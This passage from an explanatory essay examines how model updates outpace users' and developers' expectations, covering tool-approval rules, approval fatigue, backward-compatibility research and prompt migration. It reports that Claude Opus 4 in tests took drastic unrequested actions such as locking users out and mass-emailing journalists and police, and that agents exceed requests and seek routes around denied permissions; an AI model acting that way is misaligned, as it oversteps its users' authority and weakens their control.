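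ETDI would have flagged the Desktop Commander update, but it would also flag every corrected spelling mistake. It can detect changes that a comparison of input schemas would miss, because the signed definition can include a fingerprint of the interface behind the tool. But a signature proves who made a change, not whether the change matters. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that repeated approval has to be balanced against convenience, but they do not measure how many questions users would get. The nearest available figure is the 2,004 for pinning whole definitions, about three times as many as under the rule that looks at authority.

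Web browsers faced this choice with *extensions*, small add-on programs that update automatically. If an update adds a permission serious enough to trigger a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. Other updates install without asking the user, including those that add permissions Google considers too minor for a warning. Chrome's developers deliberately keep the number of warnings low, according to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*.

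Chrome can check updates more easily than a client for AI tools can, because Google wrote the list of permissions and the warning for each one. The browser only has to look for new entries from that list. The Model Context Protocol has no comparable list. Each developer invents the arguments, so an argument named `shell` on one server may be named `mode` on another. Ameur and colleagues therefore have to compare sets of allowed values, and by default they treat unfamiliar arguments as important.

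Chrome's approach can make developers lose users. One extension's update required permission to change settings that control websites' access to things such as cookies, the camera and the microphone. Maddock reports in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* that the extension lost 50,000 users within days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an ordinary day. Maddock considered the users' reactions justified. The loss shows that people respond when an update stops an extension and asks for something alarming. It also gives developers a reason to avoid unnecessary permissions or, less helpfully, to request everything in the first release so that they never have to ask again.

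### Will anyone read the question?

All these rules rely on a person reading a prompt, but people who see many prompts stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue.

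In a more worrying experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people at their own computers. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session is what we would expect from fatigue.

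*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts a tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work may explain the approvals just as well.

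This weakens the case for asking at every new version. A user who has approved a dozen corrected descriptions without reading them may well approve the new choice of shell the same way. The more selective rule has this problem too, since Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 questions in 21 months could still lead users to approve changes without thinking. They tested no users, so nobody knows how many of those questions people would find pointless or how many dangerous changes they would refuse.

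Clients could ask fewer questions by asking once per release instead of once per tool. The 84 changes that the labeling program flagged arrived in only 20 updates, so a single question about the phone server's new file paths could have replaced dozens. Making the question look different from everyday prompts would also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people will read a question if it seems to need a decision.

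Another option is to narrow the original approval. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that lets users approve a tool for a particular folder or recipient and asks again only when a call goes outside those limits. In a study of 16 people, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones under the usual prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The researchers did not test it on tools that change, but in principle it could handle many such updates well, because it would ask about a new destination for data only when the agent tried to use it. The user would then judge a specific action instead of a list of arguments.

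### The same tools with a better model

A server's developer can change what a tool does without changing its definition. For example, a tool for sending reports might start copying in a whole department while its name, description and arguments stay the same. Rules that compare input schemas would not detect this, as Ameur and colleagues make clear. ETDI's fingerprint of the underlying interface would help only if that interface changed too.

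The harder case is when the tools stay the same and the model improves. An input schema describes which calls a tool will accept, not how well the agent can choose and combine them. With version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a weak model might manage to list a folder, while a stronger one could write and run a program that reorganizes the entire disk. Both would use the same two arguments, and the user's approval covers both.

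Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that already did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. According to the study, agents are also designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. A more capable model will probably find more of these routes, and it may take an old instruction further than its author expected.

In the bookkeeper's case, the payment tool did not change between Monday and Wednesday. The rule from Ameur and colleagues starts when a server publishes a changed tool, and this server had published nothing, so the rule would not have applied. The tool's signature would still have been valid under ETDI. To catch the change, the client would have had to review every standing approval when the new model arrived, and users would then have faced a long list of questions about tools that had not changed.

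## Why do people misjudge a system after it improves?

When an update improves the model but leaves its tools unchanged, checking the tools won't alert users to the improvement. They have to revise their own idea of what the system can do, which comes mostly from watching the old version. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to measure how much an update conflicts with users' experience of the previous version. They also found that people can do worse with a more accurate system than with the one it replaced.

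Their example is a doctor who decides which patients should join an expensive support program after they leave the hospital. An AI system predicts who will be readmitted, and it is right 95% of the time. After a year, the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she keeps accepting its advice about them when she should now be checking it.

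### Counting what an update breaks

The *compatibility score* of an update is the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right. If h₁ is the old system and h₂ the new one,

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both get right) ÷ (cases that h₁ gets right)

The score ranges from 0, when the new system fails on everything the old one got right, to 1, when the update introduces no new errors. Cases that only the new system gets right don't count, so accuracy can rise a lot while the score stays low.

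A high score doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old version is right about 950 of them and the new one about 980. The new version's 20 errors could all be about elderly patients, whose predictions she has stopped checking. Even if the old version judged all 20 correctly, the score would be 930/950, or about 0.98.

Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for a particular user. An update is compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and that user trusted it. By this standard, the same update could be harmless to a doctor who treats only young adults. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that how much a change matters depends on what it means in practice for the people relying on the system.

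Ordinary training aims for accuracy without regard to the previous version, so it does nothing to keep the compatibility score high, though developers can add a penalty for new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die, and whether a borrower would fail to repay. More data improved every model, yet the compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. A score of 0.40 means that the better model was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor had gotten right. These were small statistical models, and going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a new language model fails where the old one succeeded.

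### How a better assistant can cost money

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test the effect on people. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin, which labeled each object defective or not. A worker who accepted the label earned $0.04 if it was right and lost $0.16 if it was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute", which always labeled the object correctly but earned the worker nothing.

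Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and one bad acceptance canceled the earnings from four good ones, so a worker who accepted everything would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, which might be on every blue square. Because the researchers generated the true answers at random, workers could improve only by getting better at predicting Marvin, not at inspecting objects.

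The game lasted 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% after the first 75. For some workers, the errors stayed within the same kind of object or shrank to part of it, such as small blue squares. For others, the errors moved to objects that Marvin used to get right. These workers did worse than they would have done without the update, because they had to learn the new pattern by making mistakes. Workers whose update brought no new errors did better than before.

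The game was designed to penalize mistakes heavily, and 75 rounds left little time to recover from them. With smaller penalties or more rounds, the more accurate Marvin might have led to better results in both cases.

In an invented example with the same payments, the old system is right on 80 of 100 objects. The user trusts it on exactly those 80, computes the other 20, and earns $3.20. The new system is right on 85, and the user's earnings now depend on which 15 objects it gets wrong.

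| Where the new system's 15 errors fall | User with old habits | User who has relearned | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 20 the user never trusted | $3.20 | $3.40 | 1 |
| 10 among the trusted 80 | $1.20 | $3.40 | 0.875 |
| Evenly: 12 among the trusted 80 | $0.80 | $3.40 | 0.85 |

In the middle row, the user with old habits accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, gaining $2.80 and losing $1.60, for a net of $1.20. This is slightly better than the user would do if the errors were spread evenly over all 100 objects. In that case, 12 errors would fall among the trusted 80, and the user would net only $0.80. An update can therefore hurt people who have learned the old system well even when its errors follow no unusual pattern.

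The user in the middle row misjudges the system in two ways. *Overtrust* means relying on a system where it fails, as the user does on the 10 new errors. *Undertrust* means declining to rely on a system where it would succeed, as the user does on 15 of the 20 objects still computed by hand. Overtrust costs the user $1.60 and undertrust costs $0.60, which add up to the gap between $1.20 and $3.40. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites research linking inaccurate pictures of a system to over-reliance and to unwarranted skepticism. The same person can show both after one update, so advice to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would correct only one of them.

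Users also lose money while they relearn the system. Each wrong answer they accept on a formerly safe object loses them $0.16, whereas the old system would have earned them $0.04, so they are $0.20 worse off. A user who accepts five such answers before noticing the change is $1.00 behind. Once the user knows the new system, it earns only $0.20 more per 100 objects than the old one did, so recovering the dollar takes another 500 objects. If the developer releases the next update before then, the user may never come out ahead.

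### Guessing from one answer to the next

Marvin labeled one kind of object, so workers could find its weak spot by trial and error. Language models do so many things that nobody can try them all, so people see a few answers and guess how well the model does everything else.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this habit of guessing the *human generalization function*. They use a mathematical example to show how it can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries both may give the first only arithmetic questions and give the second all three kinds, assuming it can do single-variable calculus too. If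 the three kinds are equally common, the first model correctly answers every question the user gives it, while the second correctly answers two-thirds.

The gap in the second model's ability does harm because a person with that mix of abilities would be very unusual. Vafa and colleagues found real examples of such gaps in Meta's Llama 2. It tracked the changing positions of players in one soccer puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a plain arithmetic problem wrong. After seeing the first answer in each pair, people became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

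To measure how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate, so the researchers favored pairs that were more likely to change it. They then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict when people's beliefs would change, and used its predictions in place of human judgments to score eight models.

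For a single question, the score before normalization is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the predicted human belief that it will answer correctly, and α says how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Someone with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1, that threshold is 50%, which might suit a person brainstorming names for a cat. With α = 99 it is 99%, which is closer to what a person needs from medical advice.

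At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. That makes sense, because people see a stronger model answer more questions correctly and then expect it to be right on questions it will get wrong.

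The reversal is less alarming than it sounds. The gap at the top threshold is 0.013, and it depends on BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing one answer. At that threshold, wrong answers get nearly all the weight, and normalization removes most of the effect of their number, so the score mainly reflects how much people doubted the model on the questions it failed. A model that fails less often could score worse and still do less damage overall. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca are also old models, and people have had years to learn how unevenly language models perform. The calculus example holds up better than the ranking because it doesn't depend on any particular model.

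BERT predicted that people would change their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People learn that a system has gained an ability by seeing it succeed, but successes seem to change their beliefs less often than failures do.

### Beliefs that stay put

Even people who get clear feedback often don't revise their opinion of a system, or at least don't report a new one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar checks, travel plans and questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. In every round, participants saw the assistant's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right in future.

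The researchers compared these ratings with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would recommend. If a person starts out believing that the assistant is right with probability p₀, and that belief is worth S earlier observations, then after c correct answers and f failures the belief should be

(S·p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

On average, people adjusted their ratings in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They also carried their opinion from one task into the next. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting rating 3 to 4 points higher in the next, although the assistant's accuracy differed between tasks. A user who has given up on an assistant for spreadsheets may therefore start with a low opinion of its travel planning.

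In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalyzed the data and found that the average was misleading, because the typical participant did not learn at half speed. The rating did not change at all in 67.3% of rounds. In the rounds when it did change, it moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule recommends.

Some unchanged ratings look like a failure to learn. Participants who never moved the slider in 30 rounds saw evidence that contradicted their ratings about as strongly as everyone else did. Both groups began about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy. By the end of a task, those who never moved the slider were still about 30 points off, while the others had narrowed the gap to 21. But an unchanged rating doesn't prove that the participant's belief stayed the same. Participants may have rounded, grown tired of the slider, or thought a two-point change not worth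 reporting. Analyzing only the ratings that changed, however, makes people look like better learners than they are.

People changed their ratings most often in the first three rounds of a task, in about 37% of cases, and less often after that. If the same thing happens over months of real use, most updates will arrive after the period when people pay the most attention. This is a guess, because the assistant in this experiment followed a script with fixed accuracy and was never updated.

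Good reasoning can also produce a stale expectation. Suppose a user has watched an assistant attempt some task 50 times and succeed in 10. An update then raises its success rate to 90%, and it succeeds in 9 of the next 10 attempts. A user who doesn't know about the update and applies Bayes' rule perfectly will now put its chance of success at 19 in 60, or 32%, because 50 of the 60 observations come from before the update. If the user knew about the update and treated the old record as worth only five attempts, the same ten results would bring the estimate to 67%. Long experience with a system is normally a reason to trust someone's judgment of it, but after a silent update it makes their estimate take longer to correct.

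Participants in these experiments got feedback. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that in ordinary work, people typically find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. A manager who overrules an assistant's sales forecasts may never learn that they have become good. Undertrust can therefore last indefinitely, while overtrust tends to end in a visible mistake. The paper adds that new models often appear within months, so even people who learn from experience can have outdated beliefs. Some users also discount AI regardless of its track record, for example because they believe only a human can understand their particular situation.

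### Mistaking a different system for a better one

So far, people have been too slow to notice real changes. They can also see an improvement where the evidence for one is thin.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, asked people to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous. An AI helped by giving its own verdict and highlighting two features, such as gill spacing, as its reasons. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced that the model was being updated. For the next 15, every participant got the same verdicts, but some saw the same kinds of reasons as before and others saw mostly new ones. Nobody learned whether the verdicts were correct.

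Among the 98 participants who had understood the old model best, those who saw a bigger change in the model's reasons tended to think its accuracy had risen. Those who thought so also trusted the model more and were more satisfied with it. But they could not have known from the reasons alone that accuracy had risen. They may have assumed that updates improve a model, and so taken a big visible change as a sign of a big improvement.

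People can mistake a change in a system's style for a change in its ability. Some people took different reasons for the same verdict as a sign of ability, although such a difference is closer to a new style than to a new ability. An assistant that sounds more confident after an update could mislead its users in the same way.

The effect on behavior was much weaker than the effect on opinion. Across the 361 participants kept in the analysis, Wang and Yin found no reliable sign that changing the reasons affected how often people followed the advice. In a second experiment, participants predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Trust and satisfaction rose when the new reasons fitted common sense, such as a borrower's income, and fell when they did not, such as the month in which the loan was issued. Again, there was no reliable sign of a change in how often people followed the advice.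 A provider that surveys its users after an update could therefore learn a good deal about how they feel but little about what they now let the system decide.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper on using demonstrations to help people judge an updated system, cites earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

### Abilities that nobody asks for

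Marvin suggested a label for every object, so users only had to decide whether to accept it. With a language or image model, users have to ask first, and they tend to ask for what worked last time. An *unused ability* is something a system can do that its users never request, or request in a way that doesn't trigger it. It differs from undertrust because users may have no opinion about the ability.

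Jahani, Manning and colleagues, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the improvement from an upgrade depends on the user's instructions. In December 2023, they gave 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing *prompts*, or instructions, for an image model. Each person used either DALL-E 2 or a version of its stronger successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts, and the best results earned a large bonus.

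People with the stronger model produced closer copies. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and built more on their own earlier attempts, though nobody had told them what the model could do. To separate the model's contribution from the users', the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 and split the total gain into two parts:

- the *model effect*, which is the result of old prompts on the new model minus the result of old prompts on the old model;
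- the *prompting effect*, which is the result of new prompts on the new model minus the result of old prompts on the new model.

The better model accounted for 51% of the gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, and changes in how people wrote prompts accounted for 48%. The longer prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no clear benefit when run on DALL-E 2. Writing short prompts may have been sensible with the old model, but keeping that habit would have missed about half of the gain from the new one.

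In a second experiment, in the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary organizations, such as a family brewery in Vermont. The stronger model again did better and people again wrote longer prompts for it, but this time 92.7% of the gain came from the model, and the 7.2% from the prompts was too small to distinguish from zero. A logo has no single right answer, so the model can do well with a vague request, but it can't supply the missing details when the user needs one exact result. Another language model judged the logos, because ranking them took nearly 21 million comparisons. When the researchers tried to check its judgments against human ones, they found that people often disagreed about which logo was better, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

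Some participants used a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, without their knowledge, before the image model received them. This was the normal behavior of OpenAI's service for developers. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58% of the better model's advantage, apparently because it added details that were not in the target picture. It made no clear difference for logos. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder to learn what a model can do, because users judge its response to words they did not write.

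DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are now old models, and no participant went through an upgrade. Each person used one model for less than half an hour and had no long-held habits to change. Those with the stronger model also saw a new picture after every attempt, which is nearly ideal feedback. People who switch versions during a busy week would probably adapt more slowly, so the experiment may understate how much ability goes unused.

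Past disappointments can keep people from trying a system again after it improves. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), researchers showed people tasks that an AI agent could take on for them. One participant thought the proposed actions would help her but doubted, from her experience with AI, that the agent could carry them out. She may well have been right, but if she never lets an agent try, she won't find out when agents become able to do these tasks.

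### When the system can act on its own

In all these experiments, a person decided whether to act on the system's output. Marvin could recommend a label but could not ship a faulty part. Underestimating a system is fairly harmless in that setup. In the invented example, undertrust cost the user $0.60 in missed earnings, and the user who never noticed an update that added no new errors still made $3.20.

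The bookkeeper in the opening example also underestimated the assistant, but that assistant acted on its own. When a system only gives advice, people who underestimate it do the work themselves. If it can act, they may leave a permission in place because they think the system can't use it. Underestimating an agent can therefore cause the same harm as trusting it too much.

The compatibility score would not have revealed the danger, because it counts only tasks that the system used to get right and now gets wrong. An assistant that still lists every invoice correctly, but has also begun to pay them, gets a perfect score of 1. The test for backward compatibility in the previous section has a similar limit, since it counts only requests that stop working.

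None of the experiments described here gave a system the ability to take a new kind of action. Bansal and colleagues changed accuracy on a fixed task, Wang and Yin changed explanations, and Jahani and colleagues compared two models that both made pictures. Biswas and colleagues studied how people form beliefs, as did Vafa and colleagues, but neither group updated a system. These studies therefore don't show how long people take to notice that an assistant that used to list invoices can now pay them.

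Users may notice a new capability like this quickly, since a payment is far more conspicuous than a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, and a single one would correct the bookkeeper's belief. But the payment that reveals the capability can also do the harm. A worker who misjudged Marvin lost 16 cents and had dozens of rounds left to do better, whereas the bookkeeper found out only after the assistant had paid a forged invoice.

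Biswas and colleagues warn that even people who change their beliefs about a system may not change how much they rely on it. Their study compared beliefs and reliance only loosely, so how often this happens is unknown. For example, a bookkeeper might read on Tuesday evening that the assistant has become better at filling in forms, and believe it. They would still have to remember that they gave it access to the payment page a year ago, and realize before Wednesday that the improvement affects what it can do there.

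## How do developers come to depend on behavior nobody promised?

The bookkeeper would have had to remember a permission granted a year earlier. Developers have the same problem with many more things to remember, because their code is full of assumptions about the model that they have forgotten. Few of these assumptions are written down, so a provider can change a behavior without knowing that anyone relied on it.

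Software engineers know this problem as *Hyrum's law*, after Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google who worked on code that many other programs used. Wright noticed that even the simplest changes could cause failures in distant systems. According to the law, once a system has enough users, each behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whether or not the developers promised it in the documentation. For example, if a function has always returned a result within a millisecond, some program will fail when the function starts taking a second.

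### Releases that should have been safe

A *behavioral breaking change* alters behavior that others rely on without changing the documented interface. One occurred in version 1.10 of Apache Commons Text, a *library*, or package of code for other programs to use. One of its functions splits a text into a list of pieces, and programs had been able to add items to that list. After a maintainer simplified the code, the list had a fixed length, and programs that tried to add an item got an error. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how easily tests miss such changes. For example, a test that splits "apple,banana" and checks for two fruits passes under both versions.

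Version numbers are supposed to show which releases are risky. Under *semantic versioning*, a common convention, a library's developers raise the first number (from 2.4 to 3.0, say) when a release may break other programs, and only the later numbers when it shouldn't. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, checked 119,879 upgrades in Maven Central, a large public collection of Java libraries. They found breaking changes in 20.1% of the releases that should have had none, though the yearly rate fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. These changes affected only 7.9% of the programs that used the libraries, because most of the changes were in code that no program called. Hyrum's law is therefore an exaggeration, at least for libraries of ordinary size.

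Ochoa and colleagues counted only changes that stop a program from connecting to a library, such as the removal of a function. Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, looked for changes in what the functions do. They made 30,548 library updates in Java projects and ran each project's tests. Tests failed after 2.3% of the updates, and about two-thirds of the behavioral breaking changes that caused these failures came from releases numbered as safe updates.

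The true rate is probably higher, because tests reveal only changes in behavior they check, and 43% of the projects the researchers considered had no tests. Monce and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers planted faults in libraries that projects used. The projects' tests caught 47% of the faults in libraries used directly and 35% of those in libraries used indirectly.

Documentation often omits changes in a library's behavior. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke Me?*, cite a finding that developers had documented only 27.7% of the behavioral incompatibilities in one set of libraries. Even a developer who sees a test fail may struggle to find the cause. In one of their examples, a chatbot plugin used a library to pick three random venues but got only one after an upgrade. Six tests failed, and none of the error messages mentioned the library. The researchers collected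 100 such cases, in which the median difference between the old and new library versions was 115,866 lines of code.

### When the interface is ordinary language

Developers who use a model through an API don't even have those lines to read, and they have less documentation to rely on. A library's documentation lists what each function takes and returns, but a model takes and returns text, and no document can list everything it might write.

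Developers fill this gap by trial and error. They add sentences to a prompt until the model stops making a particular mistake. They write a *parser*, code that extracts the part of a reply their program needs, to fit the model's usual wording. They decide which outputs to check based on the mistakes they have seen. All of this work suits the usual behavior and weaknesses of one version of the model.

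Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, showed how much could depend on such habits. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and sent each reply unedited to a website that runs and tests code. In March, 52% of the replies passed, but in June only 10% did. The June version had started adding marks that chat windows use to display code neatly, and these stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the March version still scored 52%, but the June version scored 70%. The formatting change had made an improvement look like a decline, though the improvement was only nine more problems solved.

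In another test, the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version consistently capitalized the first letter of the answer. A program that looks for a lowercase "yes" would miss the answer, though a person would hardly notice the change.

The study became famous for a different result, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In the study's first version, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime," so neither was testing the numbers. They also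 objected that the researchers had not checked whether the June code was correct once the extra marks were removed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added that check, which produced the 70% figure, and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. On the mixed set, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version called nearly every number composite, as the critics had said, but the March version seemed to do better than guessing. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew their composites at random, so many were even and easy to recognize, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a small factor.

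The critics' larger point was that a model's behavior can change without the model losing any ability. They argued that models gain their abilities in a long first stage of training, which companies don't repeat, while later *fine-tuning* mostly affects which abilities appear in response to a given prompt. That division has become less clear since 2023, because companies now also use later training to improve skills such as reasoning. But the critics' argument was a fair reading of these results, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the distinction does little to help developers whose products have stopped working.

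If fine-tuning can hide an ability, it can also reveal one the model already had. That ability is an added capability for users who had never seen it, even if the model has learned nothing new.

### Newer evidence

Developers have also run into this problem with later models. Tursio, a company that makes search software for business databases, had adjusted its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test in its suite. With the same prompts, GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3% of the tests and GPT-4.1 98%. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), who work at the company, explain that GPT-4.1 no longer filled in what the prompts left unsaid. If a customer asked how something had changed "over time," for instance, it did not sort the results by date. The staff rewrote the prompts with explicit rules, including one to infer columns that the question doesn't name, and GPT-4.1 then passed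 every test.

Behavior can also change while the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect in a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o that appeared in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain this. That may be right, but the June result was exactly zero every time, which a fault in the measuring software might also produce.

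### When a weakness was the safeguard

In most of these cases something stopped working, which gave people a chance to notice. But Hyrum's law applies to failures too, because users can observe them like any other behavior. If a model has never been able to do something, people will come to rely on that inability, usually without thinking of it as a safeguard. For example, Google's Maps customers relied on their keys not giving access to anything private.

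Vague instructions are especially likely to depend on an assistant's limitations. The bookkeeper's "deal with the invoices" could always have meant paying them, but nobody had to rule that out while the assistant could only make lists. After the update, the same instruction could lead the assistant to pay them.

The 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou includes a harmless example of a weakness that disappeared. The researchers tested an agent from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its answers matched the correct ones 1.2% of the time with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% of the time with the June version. The researchers attribute the low March score partly to formatting. In one case, GPT-4 found the right answer but didn't word its reply as the agent's software required, so the agent returned an error.

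A developer who tried this agent in March would have concluded that it hardly worked. If it had been able to send emails instead of searching Wikipedia, the developer might reasonably have seen no need to limit its recipients. By June the same code would have been sending many more emails, partly because the model had become better at following a format. The developer could not have predicted this from benchmarks of the model's knowledge.

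### Old instructions, stronger models

Developers often write instructions to overcome a weakness, and the instructions stay in the prompt after the weakness is gone. Suppose a model often fails to use its search tool when it should. The developer adds a line saying that it MUST use the tool, and the model now uses it about as often as it should. A later model that follows the line every time will search even when there is nothing to look up.

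*Model Migration Guide*, which covers moving programs to Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, advises developers to tone down this kind of "CRITICAL: YOU MUST" instruction because these models follow the system prompt much more closely. OpenAI gave a similar warning about GPT-4.1. Tripathi and colleagues quote its guide as saying that "existing instructions are followed more closely" and that the model infers unstated rules less strongly. An unnecessary search wastes a little time and money, but the same instruction could be expensive if the tool issues refunds.

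Anthropic described a more serious version of this problem in May 2025, in the *system card* (a report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Opus 4. According to the passage quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the model seemed to take initiative more readily than its predecessors when working as an agent. This made it more helpful in ordinary coding, but it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police, in tests where the user was doing something seriously wrong, the model had access to a command line, and the system prompt included an instruction like "take initiative." Anthropic advised caution with such instructions in situations that might look ethically questionable.

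Anthropic also said that this behavior was not new and had appeared only in tests with unusually broad tool access and special instructions, so the system card is weak evidence that ordinary users were in danger. It also describes a change in what the model would do more than in what it could do, but either kind of change can make a developer's expectations outdated. A developer might have written "take initiative" to stop an earlier model from asking a question at every step, and learned from experience that the phrase was safe.

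Such effects are hard to predict, as the advice for the same generation of models shows. Anthropic told developers that Claude 4 models followed instructions more precisely than earlier models, so anyone who liked how the earlier ones went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. Developers might expect Opus 4 to do less on its own after reading this advice, but more after reading the system card. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now has separate pages for individual models. It advises developers to assume that a technique naming a specific model was measured on that model, and to check it with their own tests before using it with another.

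Many developers don't seem to test their programs when they switch models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied thousands of public code changes that moved programs away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google were retiring. Most developers only replaced one model name with another. About 8% of the changes modified prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. These figures are rough, because developers can test without saying so, and two people who checked a sample by hand agreed that only 62% of the changes in it were genuine migrations.

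Kim also estimates that 82% of the migrations happened after the old model had shut down, when developers have little time to reconsider old instructions. In one program, the error handling hid the failure by labeling every dog a golden retriever.

### What regression tests catch

*Regression testing* means running the same tests before and after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. It is the standard defense against behavioral breaking changes, and it works for language models too, as Tursio's suite shows. But it takes more work with language models, because they can give different answers to the same request and developers have to run each test several times. Developers also have to decide whether to adapt the prompt to the new model before they judge it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes one company's approach, says that forced migrations come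 about once a year and that testing by hand is too expensive at that pace.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a more systematic approach:

1. Developers write a *production contract*, a list of measurable rules for the model's behavior in their product. For a coding assistant, the rules might be that at least 95% of its database code passes the tests, that all its structured output is valid, and that none of its code fails a security check.
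2. They sort their tests into categories by the kind of damage a failure would do, and score each category separately.
3. A *compatibility gate* compares the scores with the contract and holds back the update for review if any category falls short.

Separate scores help because an average can hide a change. For example, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a Claude model's bias toward yes or no halved between June and August while a related one stayed the same, even though the model's weights were fixed.

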